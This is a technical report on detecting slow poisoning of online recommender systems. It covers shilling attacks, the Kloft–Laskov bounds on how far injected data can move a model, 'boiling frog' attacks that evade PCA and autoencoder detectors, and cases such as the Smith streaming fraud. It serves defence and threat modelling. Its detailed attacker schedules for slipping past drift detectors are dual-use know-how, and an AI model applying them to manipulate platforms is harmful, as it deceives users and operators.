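# Detecting slow poisoning of online recommender systems by coordinated fake accounts

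## Online recommenders, fake accounts and drift

A recommender system is software that ranks items, such as films, songs or products, for each user, based mostly on what that user and others have clicked, played, bought or rated. An online recommender updates its model with new activity continuously or at short intervals. Frequent updates keep the recommendations current, but they also let anyone who controls enough accounts supply part of the data the model learns from. Researchers have studied this manipulation since the early 2000s as shilling attacks, in which attackers inject fake user profiles to promote or demote chosen items. Slow poisoning is shilling spread over weeks so that no single day's activity looks abnormal.

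### How a recommender learns from interactions

Some recommenders work from descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre and cast. Collaborative filtering instead infers what a person will like from the past behaviour of many users. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes a form of it that had done very well in the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings. Matrix factorisation gives each user u a vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ. Each vector is a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers that the system works out from the data. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Working systems usually add an overall average and an offset for each user and item, since some people rate harshly and some films please nearly everybody.

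To learn the vectors, the system goes through the known ratings one at a time. For a rating rᵤᵢ it computes the error of its own prediction,

eᵤᵢ = rᵤᵢ − qᵢ · pᵤ

and then adjusts both vectors so as to shrink that error:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ (eᵤᵢ pᵤ − λ qᵢ)

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ (eᵤᵢ qᵢ − λ pᵤ)

Here γ sets the step size, and λ is a small constant that pulls the vectors towards zero, which makes the model less likely to fit noise.

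One click can change an item's score for other users. Suppose each vector has two numbers, γ = 0.1, λ = 0.02, and a click counts as a rating of 1. A user at (0.8, 0.4) and an item at (0.5, 0.5) give a score of 0.60. The user clicks, so the error is 0.40, and the item's vector moves to (0.531, 0.515). This raises the item's score for a second user at (0.9, 0.1), who has never seen it, from 0.50 to 0.53.

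Collaborative filtering depends on this spillover, and shilling attacks exploit it. Apart from the small λ term, the change in the second user's score is γeᵤᵢ times the dot product of the two users' vectors, so a click has the most effect on the scores of users who resemble the clicker. The formula is the same whether or not the click is genuine. Koren and colleagues mention adversarial users who try to tilt the ratings of particular items, and they allow for a confidence weight on each observation so that doubtful ones count for less, but using these weights still requires deciding which observations are doubtful.

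Current industrial models still use these vectors, with large neural networks on top. The vectors are stored in embedding tables, which have a row for each user, item or other category. These tables contain the vast majority of the parameters, according to *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A training step changes only the rows for users and items that occur in the current batch.

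### Periodic retraining and continuous updating

Under periodic retraining, the operator collects interactions, trains a new model on the batch and replaces the old model with it. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports that such pipelines in industry have an end-to-end delay of hours to days. Under online learning, the system applies updates like the one above as each event or small batch arrives. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data removes its effect, but a model that learns incrementally keeps the effect of each update until later events overwrite it.

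Matrix factorisation also works in the incremental mode. In *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026), a factorisation model started with 60 per cent of the training ratings in KuaiRec, a public dataset of video viewing, and received the rest in 30 batches of about 50,000. The model took around 200 milliseconds to incorporate each batch, and its error on test ratings fell from 0.827 to 0.809.

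*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gave an early full account of a large production system of this kind, at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system trains first on historical data, then keeps training as new data arrives. One queue carries users' actions and another carries the inputs the model had for each request. A joining program matches the two to produce training examples. Training machines use these examples to update their copy of the parameters, then send the changes to the machines that serve users. They send changed embedding rows every few minutes, but send the neural network's weights only once a day, when traffic is lowest, because those weights change much more slowly. The embeddings, which describe individual users and items, are therefore the fastest-changing part of the model, and they are also the part that a campaign to promote one item affects.

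Frequent updates were meant to keep up with users' shifting interests, and they improved predictions in both tests, though by very different amounts. Liu and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. On a public dataset of advertisement clicks, AUC was about 79.4 per cent without online training, 79.66 per cent when the served model was updated every five hours, and 79.80 per cent when it was updated every 30 minutes. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days.

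Updating recommenders within an hour of new user activity is now well established. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommender of the streaming service Yandex Music, which groups each listener's events into sessions, filters them for fraud and bots, trains on the rest and delivers new weights every 10 minutes. The median event takes 45 minutes to reach an updated production model, and 99% take no more than 60. In *Rec-Distill*, which uses data from TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call continuous learning from streaming data a core requirement of recommendation systems. According to *TAGR* (2026), the Chinese video platform Kuaishou also trains continually for its live-stream advertising, which reaches more than 400 million users a day, and periodically copies the new parameters to its serving machines.

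Many systems are still updated daily. At Netflix, *GenPage* (2026) trains the previous day's model further each day on a mix of the latest data and a sample of older data, with larger training passes in between. The model in *X-split Argus* (2026) trains daily on the most recent three days of data, and its advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day without new training. Sometimes the delay comes from the quantity being predicted. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) predicts how long a viewer will watch a given streamer over a future period, and the total is unknown until the period ends.

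In the Netflix test, a viewer's latest actions quickly changed that viewer's own recommendations, and the effect faded after a day or two. Such changes come from the recent history that the model takes as input. A viewer's actions can affect other people's recommendations only by changing the model's shared parameters.

A slow poisoning campaign that runs for weeks spans many model updates, whether they happen every ten minutes or once a day. An operator with daily updates therefore needs a drift detector about as much as one that updates every ten minutes. Frequent updates do change the model a lot in normal operation. In a ByteDance production system that Yu and colleagues examined, more than 10 per cent of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes, so a detector cannot treat change in itself as suspicious.

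### Shilling attacks

Shilling attacks are named after the shill, a person who praises a product while hiding a stake in it. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) applied the term to groups of accounts that join a recommender to vouch for particular items. They distinguished "push" attacks, which promote their target items, from "nuke" attacks, which demote them. They also named a third possible aim, spoiling everyone's recommendations so that users stop trusting the system. Competing platforms are often behind such attacks, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

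Fake profiles interact with ordinary items, called filler items, as well as with their target. A profile that only promoted its target would have little in common with real users, so the recommender would give it little weight when choosing what to recommend to them. In matrix factorisation, the filler items give the fake account a vector similar to those of the users it is meant to influence.

Lam and Riedl tested the idea on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommender that their research group operated. They added 25, 50 or 100 bots, which gave extreme ratings to 22 target films and rated all the others at random, either around the overall average or around each film's own average. Against an algorithm that compares users, 100 bots using each film's own average raised the number of target films in people's top 40 by 1,918 per cent. This was the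 most successful attack, but it raised the average prediction error, which operators would normally watch, by only 0.019 on a five-point scale. Lam and Riedl advised operators to "watch metrics, but worry anyway". An algorithm that compares items was much less affected.

The size of an attack depends on how it is measured. A hundred bots made up about 1.3 per cent of the accounts, but they supplied about a quarter of all ratings because each rated the whole catalogue. The attacker share, meaning the fraction of the learning data that comes from coordinated accounts, also varied widely between items. The bots supplied 85 per cent of the data for one target film, which had 17 genuine ratings, but under 4 per cent for the most-rated target, which had 2,654. Under the user-based algorithm, films with few ratings were the easiest to promote, which puts new releases at particular risk.

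Real users can then add to the damage. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shown a manipulated prediction tended to rate towards it. If that holds in general, the attack also biases some genuine ratings, and removing the fake accounts does not remove that bias.

The bots were crude. Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could catch them by looking for users with absurdly many ratings, and they expected real attacks to be subtler. They also searched MovieLens for actual shilling of new films, after a long-time user voiced suspicions, and found none. Later attacks replaced fixed recipes with profiles designed by an optimisation procedure. *SemanticShield* (2025) accordingly defines the attacker's task as choosing a set of fake interactions so that a model trained on the genuine and fake data together ranks the target items as high as possible.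 Wang and colleagues use nearly the same formula. Both treat all the fake data as present when training begins, whereas in slow poisoning they arrive a little each day, and the model has already learned from last week's by the time this week's come in.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data, or in what the model has learned from them, whatever the cause. Researchers classify it by its shape.

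Sudden drift happens at a definite moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the change in consumer behaviour at the start of COVID-19 as an example. The Netflix Prize data also contain a sudden drift early in 2004, when the mean rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes gradual drift as an old pattern phasing out while a new one takes over, so for a while the data contain both. A viewer who moves from psychological thrillers to crime dramas over a year, for example, will watch some of each during that time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) distinguishes this from incremental drift, which passes through many stages that differ so little that the change shows only over a longer period. Communications of the ACM reported an example in the Netflix data, where a typical film's ratings became more favourable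 as the DVD aged. Slow poisoning looks most like incremental drift.

In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns. For example, interest in an actor's old films may revive whenever a new one comes out. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) classifies seasonal drift as recurring drift that follows the calendar. Christmas songs, for instance, return every December. A defender can compare this December with the last one, but an actor's new films don't come out on a fixed schedule.

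These categories describe how a change unfolds and leave open who or what brought it about. A campaign can imitate any of them.

### Outlier tests and drift tests

An outlier test checks whether a single profile or day lies too far from normal, while a drift test checks whether the process that produces a sequence has changed. The two can give opposite results. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off random deviations from drift, and a real drift may contain no day that counts as an outlier.

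Suppose an item gets an average of 200 clicks a day, with a standard deviation of 14, and a campaign adds 6 clicks a day. An outlier test with a threshold of three standard deviations raises an alarm only on a day with more than 242 clicks. If daily counts follow a bell curve, this happens on only about one day in 200 during the campaign, so the test will probably raise no alarm in two months. Over 60 days, however, the campaign adds 360 clicks, which is 3.3 times the standard deviation of a 60-day total (about 108). The excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Tests such as CUSUM make use of this by adding up small deviations until they pass a threshold. The calculation assumes that daily counts vary independently around a known average, which is not true of real traffic.

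The drift test, in turn, can miss short bursts. An extra 100 clicks on a single day amount to seven standard deviations in the outlier test, but less than one in the 60-day total. An operator needs both tests, and neither shows by itself whether the extra clicks came from a campaign or from genuine new interest.

That last difficulty is the defender's main problem. The operator could stop the poisoning by freezing the model, but its recommendations would then fall further behind its users every day. So the model has to keep learning, and from little evidence. Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* describes the genuine shifts in such data as "delicate and associated with a few data instances". Fake activity can move a model only so far, but a recommender that can detect a new trend from its first few hundred followers will respond in much the same way to a few hundred coordinated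 accounts.

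## How far slow injection can move a model that keeps learning

How far fake activity can move a model depends on how quickly old data lose their weight and on how much genuine data arrive alongside the fake. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) works this out exactly for a simple detector used in network security. The detector keeps an average of past data, called the centroid, and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance r of that average. Only accepted points enter the average. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a point outside this boundary can send points just inside it, which moves the average and the boundary towards that point.

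The result matters for recommenders because many of their quantities, such as an item's offset or mean rating, are also averages of recent behaviour. It also matters for drift detectors that compare today's data with a sliding reference window. The window is drawn from the same recent behaviour, so a campaign can shift the detector's baseline as well as the recommender.

### Memory sets the speed

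Kloft and Laskov measure displacement in radii, so a displacement of 1 means the average has moved by r. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the current average and places every point at the edge of the accepted region, always in the same direction. At first, they also assume that no genuine data arrive during the attack.

Suppose the detector has averaged n clean points and never discards anything. The first attack point moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points the displacement D is

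D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Moving the average by D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) attack points. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move it one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,100 for three. Nelson and Joseph had found this exponential growth some years earlier, and it seemed encouraging for defenders.

Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to genuine change. A detector that has averaged a million points hardly responds to the next thousand, whoever sent them, which defeats the purpose of learning online. Practical systems therefore limit their memory. In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyse most fully, each new point gets a weight of 1/n and all the older data shrink in proportion. Every attack point then moves the average by the same amount, and

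D = i/n

With n = 1,000, one radius now costs 1,000 points, two cost 2,000 and three cost 3,000.

Choosing more carefully which old data to discard does not help much. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one keeps the stored data varied, but in simulations with 100 stored points the displacement still grew linearly. It grew faster in data with more dimensions, and with many dimensions this rule did worse than the plain moving average. A larger n slows the attack, but it also slows the response to real change by the same factor.

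### Attacker share sets the ceiling

In practice genuine data keep arriving, and they pull the average back. Let ν be the attacker share, so that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν. An attack point moves the average forward by 1/n. A genuine point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it moves the average back by D/n. The expected change with each arrival is therefore

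(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n

At first D is small and the attack makes steady progress. As D grows the backward pull grows with it, until the two cancel at D = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov give the expected displacement after i arrivals as

(1 − c) · ν/(1 − ν), where c = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ

Here i counts all arrivals, both genuine and fake. In the earlier formulas, every arrival was an attack point. The term c starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so the displacement rises quickly and then levels off. The table gives values in radii for a large window.

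| Attacker share | After n arrivals | After 3n arrivals | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
| 15% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The term ν/(1 − ν) in the ceiling is the number of fake points per genuine one. The ceiling does not depend on n, so a longer window gives the defender more time but does not change how far the attacker can eventually move the model. An attacker with a 2 per cent share gains almost nothing by continuing into a fourth window, and needs a larger share to move the model much further.

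The ceiling describes the average outcome. Individual runs vary around it, and they vary more when the window is small, so an average over a few dozen points can exceed the ceiling by chance. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 points and a 5 per cent share, the displacement followed the formula closely through 500,000 arrivals.

Kloft and Laskov also tested the formula on web requests recorded over ten days at a research institute. They used 20 real exploits as points an attacker might want the detector to accept. These lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the boundary, so the formula gives a required attacker share of 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. For the most distant exploit they ran, the attack succeeded with a share of 16 per cent and failed with 14. For the nearest, it succeeded with 6 per cent and failed with 4.5. Kloft and Laskov point out that shares of this size would be very expensive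 to reach on a busy website.

### A small campaign on a small item

An attacker needs far fewer fake interactions to reach a large share on a single item, as Lam and Riedl found when they used bots on rarely rated films. The share in the formula is the share of the data that the learned quantity depends on. For an item's own average, or its row in an embedding table, this is mostly the interactions with that item. On a platform with five million interactions a day, a campaign of 60 a day is about 0.001 per cent of the traffic and has practically no effect on quantities learned from everyone. If the target item gets 60 genuine interactions a day, the same campaign has a 50 per cent share of that item's data and a ceiling of one radius.

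Small items are also harder to watch. If daily clicks vary as independent random events do, an item with an average of m clicks a day has a standard deviation of about √m. A campaign that adds one standard deviation a day, well within normal variation, then supplies 1/√m fake clicks for every genuine one:

- at 10,000 genuine clicks a day, 100 extra clicks and a ceiling of 0.01 radii;
- at 200 a day, 14 extra clicks and a ceiling of 0.07;
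- at 4 a day, 2 extra clicks and a ceiling of 0.5.

The items that are easiest to move are also those where daily counts are least useful for detecting an attack. A system-wide measure of attacker share would miss all three campaigns, including the last, which matters most for its target item. Real traffic is burstier, which makes such campaigns harder to detect.

### When genuine data start to be rejected

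The formula for the ceiling assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point. But as the boundary moves, some genuine points on the side it is moving away from fall outside it. The detector rejects these points, so they no longer pull the average back, and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding a rule. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of genuine points, the operator restores a safe earlier state. Under this rule the expected displacement is at most

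(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α = 0, this bound equals the earlier one. For an attacker share of 15 per cent, it rises from 0.176 radii to 0.182 when α is 0.5 per cent, to 0.188 when α is 1 per cent and to 0.24 when α is 5 per cent. A strict limit on false alarms (a small α) preserves nearly all of the protection. On the web data, where about 0.1 per cent of normal requests already fell outside the boundary, 0.5 per cent was a reasonable limit. A much lower limit would have switched learning off most of the time, and a much higher one would have let an attack through.

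Measuring α is difficult because the operator has to know which of the rejected points were genuine. In the experiment, Kloft and Laskov had a separate set of clean requests for this. A recommender's operator would need an equivalent, such as the activity of a trusted cohort of accounts with strong evidence of being genuine. Kloft and Laskov also suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before the model learns from it. For a recommender that delivers new weights every ten minutes, a day's delay would lose most of the benefit of learning online.

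### Which assumptions hold for a recommender

The most doubtful assumption is that genuine data do not drift. The proofs treat genuine points as independent draws from one fixed distribution, centred where the average stood before the attack, and this fixed centre pulls the average back. In a recommender, the centre moves as tastes change. If real taste shifts by 0.2 radii over a season, a displacement of 0.18 from an attack is easy to mistake for further drift. The defender cannot subtract the drift to isolate the attack's effect, because nobody observes what the model would have learned from genuine data alone. Drift also makes the reset rule less reliable, since a real change in taste can push genuine points outside the old boundary.

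The proofs also assume that the attack does not change what genuine users do. But a recommender shows a promoted item to more people, and some of them click on it. These genuine clicks would not have happened without the campaign, and they may keep the item's score up after the fake accounts stop. The ceiling can then be too low, though it can also be too high if the new viewers dislike the item and give it negative feedback.

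Other assumptions are less troublesome. If the share varies, its highest value still gives an upper bound on the expected displacement. Assuming that the attacker knows the model perfectly is unrealistic, but it makes the estimate conservative.

Most recommenders have no direct equivalent of the radius, because they do not reject data outside a boundary. They do limit what a single interaction can contribute. A rating cannot exceed five stars, for example, however far the average has already moved. A plain average then shifts by the attacker's share of the ratings times the gap between the fake value and the genuine average. For an item with a genuine average of 3.5 stars, fake five-star ratings add 0.03 stars at a share of 2 per cent, about 0.23 at 15 per cent and 0.75 at 50 per cent. At high shares, the maximum shift is smaller than the centroid formula would suggest, because the fake ratings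 cannot keep rising with the average.

Training with a constant step size γ also acts much like a fixed window. An item offset updated with γ = 0.01 is roughly an average over its last 100 interactions. Some training methods shrink the step for rows that have already had many updates, so popular items behave more like the logarithmic case while new ones remain easy to move.

For a full recommender, these numbers are only a guide. Fake accounts change their own vectors as well as the item's, and a neural network on top can change the result in ways that no average captures. As in the formula, though, the model's memory should still determine how fast a campaign works, and the attacker's share of the relevant data should determine how far it can move the model.

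### The boiling frog experiments

Researchers first measured slow poisoning on systems that monitor network traffic. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic across the whole network varied mostly along four such directions, so the detector raised an alarm when the traffic on the links departed too far from them.

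The attacker in this study wanted to flood part of the network later without triggering the detector. The attacker first added irregular extra traffic along the same route, so that large swings there would count as normal when the operator next retrained the detector. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. After one week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, it missed 24 per cent.

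In the slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues named "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the poisoning each week. Increasing it by 5 per cent a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of evading detection.

The detector in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged as abnormal. When the injected traffic grew by 5 per cent a week or less, this filter removed only about 5 per cent of it. At 15 per cent growth, the filter caught a good deal in the first weeks, but the detector was missing more than 70 per cent of floods by the third week. After a month, the poisoned detector rejected no more of the injected traffic than it did in the slower attacks. Even growth of 2 per cent a week raised the miss rate above 50 per cent within ten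 weeks.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that slow poisoning needs much less injected traffic but a moderately longer campaign. By Nelson's figures, a single week of poisoning needed a jump of about 18 per cent to reach the same 50 per cent miss rate. Growth of 5 per cent a week compounds to nearly 16 per cent after three weeks, so the slow campaign at its peak was almost as large as the fast one. The clearer gain for the attacker is that traffic changed little from one week to the next, which is the comparison a detector with a sliding reference window makes. Measured against the traffic of a month earlier, the change would have been three times as large.

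The multi-week results come from simulated traffic with daily and weekly cycles but no lasting change. Nelson had six months of real Abilene data but could not use them for this test, because the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attack. He argues that a method vulnerable under ideal conditions is likely to be vulnerable in realistic ones. That is reasonable, but it does not show how fast an attack would progress while the traffic itself is drifting. Recommender data are at least as changeable, so a detector there may also fail from ordinary drift before anyone attacks it.

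### Detectors that are harder to move

A year later, the same group presented a defence in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). ANTIDOTE keeps the general design of the PCA detector but finds the main directions with a robust form of PCA, which is less influenced by a minority of extreme points. It also changes how the alarm threshold is set, to suit the new method's errors.

On clean data, ANTIDOTE did very slightly worse than ordinary PCA. With 5 per cent extra traffic, it was already better. For a given amount of poisoning in a single week, the attacker's chance of evading ANTIDOTE was about half the chance of evading PCA. Nelson also compared the detectors on each of the 144 routes through the network. ANTIDOTE was better on most of them, often by a wide margin, and on the routes where PCA did better, both were close to perfect.

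ANTIDOTE's performance against the slow attacks depended heavily on how fast the injections grew. At 5 and 15 per cent a week, the miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the injections became abnormal enough for the detector to flag and exclude from its next round of training. At 1 and 2 per cent, ANTIDOTE excluded only about 9 per cent of the injected traffic. Its miss rate was still below 20 per cent after ten weeks but was rising slowly, while ordinary PCA's had passed 50 per cent at the 2 per cent rate. The defence thus stopped the faster campaigns but delayed the slowest ones, which are the subject of this report.

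In the single-week tests, the most effective poisoning method against PCA used full knowledge of the network's traffic and was designed for PCA. The same method was the least effective of the three tried against ANTIDOTE. Nelson notes that nobody had optimised it for ANTIDOTE, so the figures do not show how ANTIDOTE would perform against an attack that had been.

At first, neural networks seemed to resist even better. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested autoencoders, which compress their input into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error signals an anomaly. The data came from a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore, and the attacker could falsify a sensor's readings, for instance by reporting a low water level when the tank was full. The detector retrained on recent readings that had raised no alarm.

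Kravchik and Shabtai could conceal only four of ten attacks on the plant, and only after making those four much smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model was enough to prevent the poisoning for three of them, and lowering the alarm threshold prevented it for the fourth. On artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to both the size of the attack and the amount of training data, much as i/n would predict. The largest attack they hid on these signals took more poisoned samples than there were clean ones.

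They attribute this to the physical laws that tie the readings together. If the reported water level rises while the inflow does not, the detector can detect the mismatch even when the level itself looks plausible, and an attacker who controls only the level sensor cannot adjust the inflow reading to match.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) later weakened this conclusion by testing a more determined attacker. The team poisoned autoencoders on several datasets and succeeded in all four attacks they tried on a simulated chemical plant, using between 4 and 11 poisoned samples each. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the detector. When the team calculated the poison for an autoencoder and used it against a different kind of neural network, all 70 attempts failed to hide the attack, although the poison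 reduced the second network's error.

Kravchik and colleagues still see some built-in resistance, since most attacks needed long sequences of poisoned samples. They also found that two detectors were harder to fool than one. In one test on artificial signals, it took 8 poisoned samples to fool a detector that looked at very short stretches of data, 5 to fool one that looked at longer stretches, and 62 to fool both at once.

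Related measurements can help a recommender detect slow poisoning. Clicks, viewing time, searches and later purchases usually move together, so a campaign that imitates only one of them will disturb the relations between them. But coordinated accounts generate all of their own behaviour and can keep it consistent, whereas an attacker who has taken over one sensor in an industrial plant does not control the others. The best supporting measurements are therefore ones the accounts do not produce, such as how genuine users respond when the system shows them the targeted item.

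More recent work studies attacks on the drift detector itself. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines tools that warn when malicious software has changed so much that a classifier trained on older samples may no longer recognise it. These tools differ from the classifiers in purpose and technique, so findings about poisoning a classifier may not hold for the detector that monitors it. The same caution applies to a recommender and its drift detector.

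### Poisoning as a control problem

The experiments above compare a handful of fixed schedules. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard treat online poisoning more generally, as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The model's parameters are the state of the system, the injected data are the control input, and the learning rule determines how one state leads to the next. The attacker looks for a sequence of inputs that brings the state near a goal with the lowest total penalty, which can include both effort and the risk of detection. A 2023 teacher-student analysis, in which one model learns from data that another supplies, uses the same approach.

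This changes the question from which single point would do the most harm to which plan would work best over the whole attack. For the moving average, Kloft and Laskov showed that taking the largest possible step each time is also the best plan overall. That no longer holds once large steps raise alarms. It may then be better to start with small steps and let the model's baseline shift before taking larger ones, as in the boiling frog schedules.

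An attacker can also adjust the plan as the system reacts. In the chemical plant, the controllers' reactions to the false readings changed other readings and could shut the plant down too early, so Kravchik and colleagues had to train one model to predict these reactions and another to choose when to act. A recommender also reacts, by showing a promoted item to new users, and an attacker can watch the rankings to see whether the campaign is working. The injected activity may therefore rise, pause or fall as the item's position changes, so a defender should not expect the same amount each day.

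In control theory terms, the attacker also has to hold the model in its displaced position. In the moving-average model, maintaining a displacement of D means supplying a share D/(1 + D) of the data for as long as the attacker wants it to last, so keeping the average 0.18 radii from its proper position requires about 15 per cent of the data. If the campaign stops, genuine data gradually reduce the displacement. With a fixed window, 37 per cent of it remains after n genuine arrivals and 5 per cent after 3n. Unless genuine users take over the promotion, the attacker has to keep injecting data, which gives a detector more evidence to find.

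A detector that never discards old data is hard to poison but, once poisoned, also hard to clean by waiting. If it starts with 1,000 clean points, shifting its average by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points. Undoing half of that shift then takes about 2,700 genuine points, and undoing 95 per cent takes about 52,000.

The defender can use the same equations to work out which campaigns a detector must catch, and how quickly. In the moving-average model, a campaign that stays below a 5 per cent share of an item's data can't move the average by more than about 0.05 radii, however long it runs. A campaign with a 50 per cent share moves it that far in about a tenth of a window. If the defender can tolerate a shift of at most 0.05 radii, and an item's window covers 1,000 interactions, the detector can miss the first campaign but must catch the second within about 100 interactions.

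## Deciding which campaigns the detector must catch

The moving-average equations show which campaigns could do harm, but which ones an operator should expect depends on what attackers want and can afford. A detector for slow poisoning has to cover campaigns that are large enough to matter but too small for an ordinary outlier test to catch on the first day. Its designers should write down the limits of that range in a threat model before they choose a test.

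### What to write down

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal, stated as something the operator can measure, such as putting a song among the top 20 recommendations for 1 per cent of listeners. The goal determines what a campaign has to change. An attacker who earns money from each play needs only the play count to rise, while one who wants new listeners needs the recommendations to change.

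The threat model should then give the number of attacker accounts and the share of the target item's activity that comes from them. The number of accounts matters because an attacker with only a few must use each one heavily, which makes them conspicuous, while getting more means creating, buying or hiring them.

Length and growth rate describe how the activity is spread over time. A campaign of 6,000 plays might add 100 a day for 60 days, or it might grow from near zero to near 200 a day over the same period. A before-and-after comparison could find the small jump on the first day of the flat campaign, but the growing campaign has no such jump.

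Finally, the designers need to list what the operator can observe. A platform normally records which account acted on which item and when, and often the device, network and payment method. It cannot see who controls an account, and it rarely finds out which campaigns it missed. Documented cases are therefore valuable even when they differ from slow poisoning.

### A fraud spread over hundreds of thousands of songs

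From 2017 to 2024 Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and collected the royalties. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls this the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

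Smith's plea establishes that he took part in a fraud. Most of the details are still allegations from the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), though much of the detail rests on Smith's own emails. Prosecutors alleged that Smith obtained more than $10 million, but the plea agreement had him forfeit just over $8 million, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

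In an email from October 2017, Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays a day altogether. At times he allegedly had as many as 10,000 active accounts. In one month of 2023, the plays totaled 80.9 million, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

Smith spread these plays thinly because the services were watching individual songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down", he wrote in 2019. By then a music company was supplying him with thousands of AI-generated songs a week. A billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would be at least 10,000 plays per song, not the couple that prosecutors wrote, but 10,000 plays over several years is only a few a day. Smith claimed in February 2024 to have generated over 4 billion plays since 2019. If he had 200,000 songs,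 which would fit the indictment's "hundreds of thousands", each averaged about 20,000 plays, or around 11 a day over five years.

Counting plays per song would have revealed little about Smith's campaign, but counting plays per account should have made it easier to detect, since 636 songs a day is one every 2.3 minutes, day and night. A threat model should therefore specify how much activity an attacker adds per account as well as per item.

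Companies did notice. A distributor warned Smith about one song in March 2018 and reported several complaints of abuse that October, and a streaming service concluded in March 2019 that he had committed fraud. He denied everything and carried on. The organisation that distributes US streaming royalties to songwriters did not stop paying him until spring 2023. For most of those years, the main problem was therefore the response to the warnings. The warnings may also have helped Smith adjust, and a detector has to be tested against attackers who adjust after being warned.

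The case is evidence only of inflated play counts. Royalties come from a common pool that the industry divides according to plays, so Smith did not need any genuine listeners, and prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that anyone's recommendations changed. The songs probably had few other listeners. If so, the attacker share of each song's plays was close to 100 per cent, however low the count, and a recommender trained on those plays would have modelled the songs almost entirely from bot activity. Whether this affected recommendations to real listeners is unknown.

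### Bought reviews on Amazon

Campaigns that try to win over customers have been measured from beginning to end. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021; final version in *Marketing Science*, 2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit people to write five-star reviews. Over nine months, their research assistants found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting this way, and the team tracked those products' reviews, ratings and sales rank on Amazon.

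These reviewers were real people in the United States with a history of reviews. They bought the product, posted the review and got their money back, and about 15 per cent of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 of these groups, with some 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to more than one. A test for automated behaviour would not flag such an account. The accounts are coordinated because the same seller pays for their reviews.

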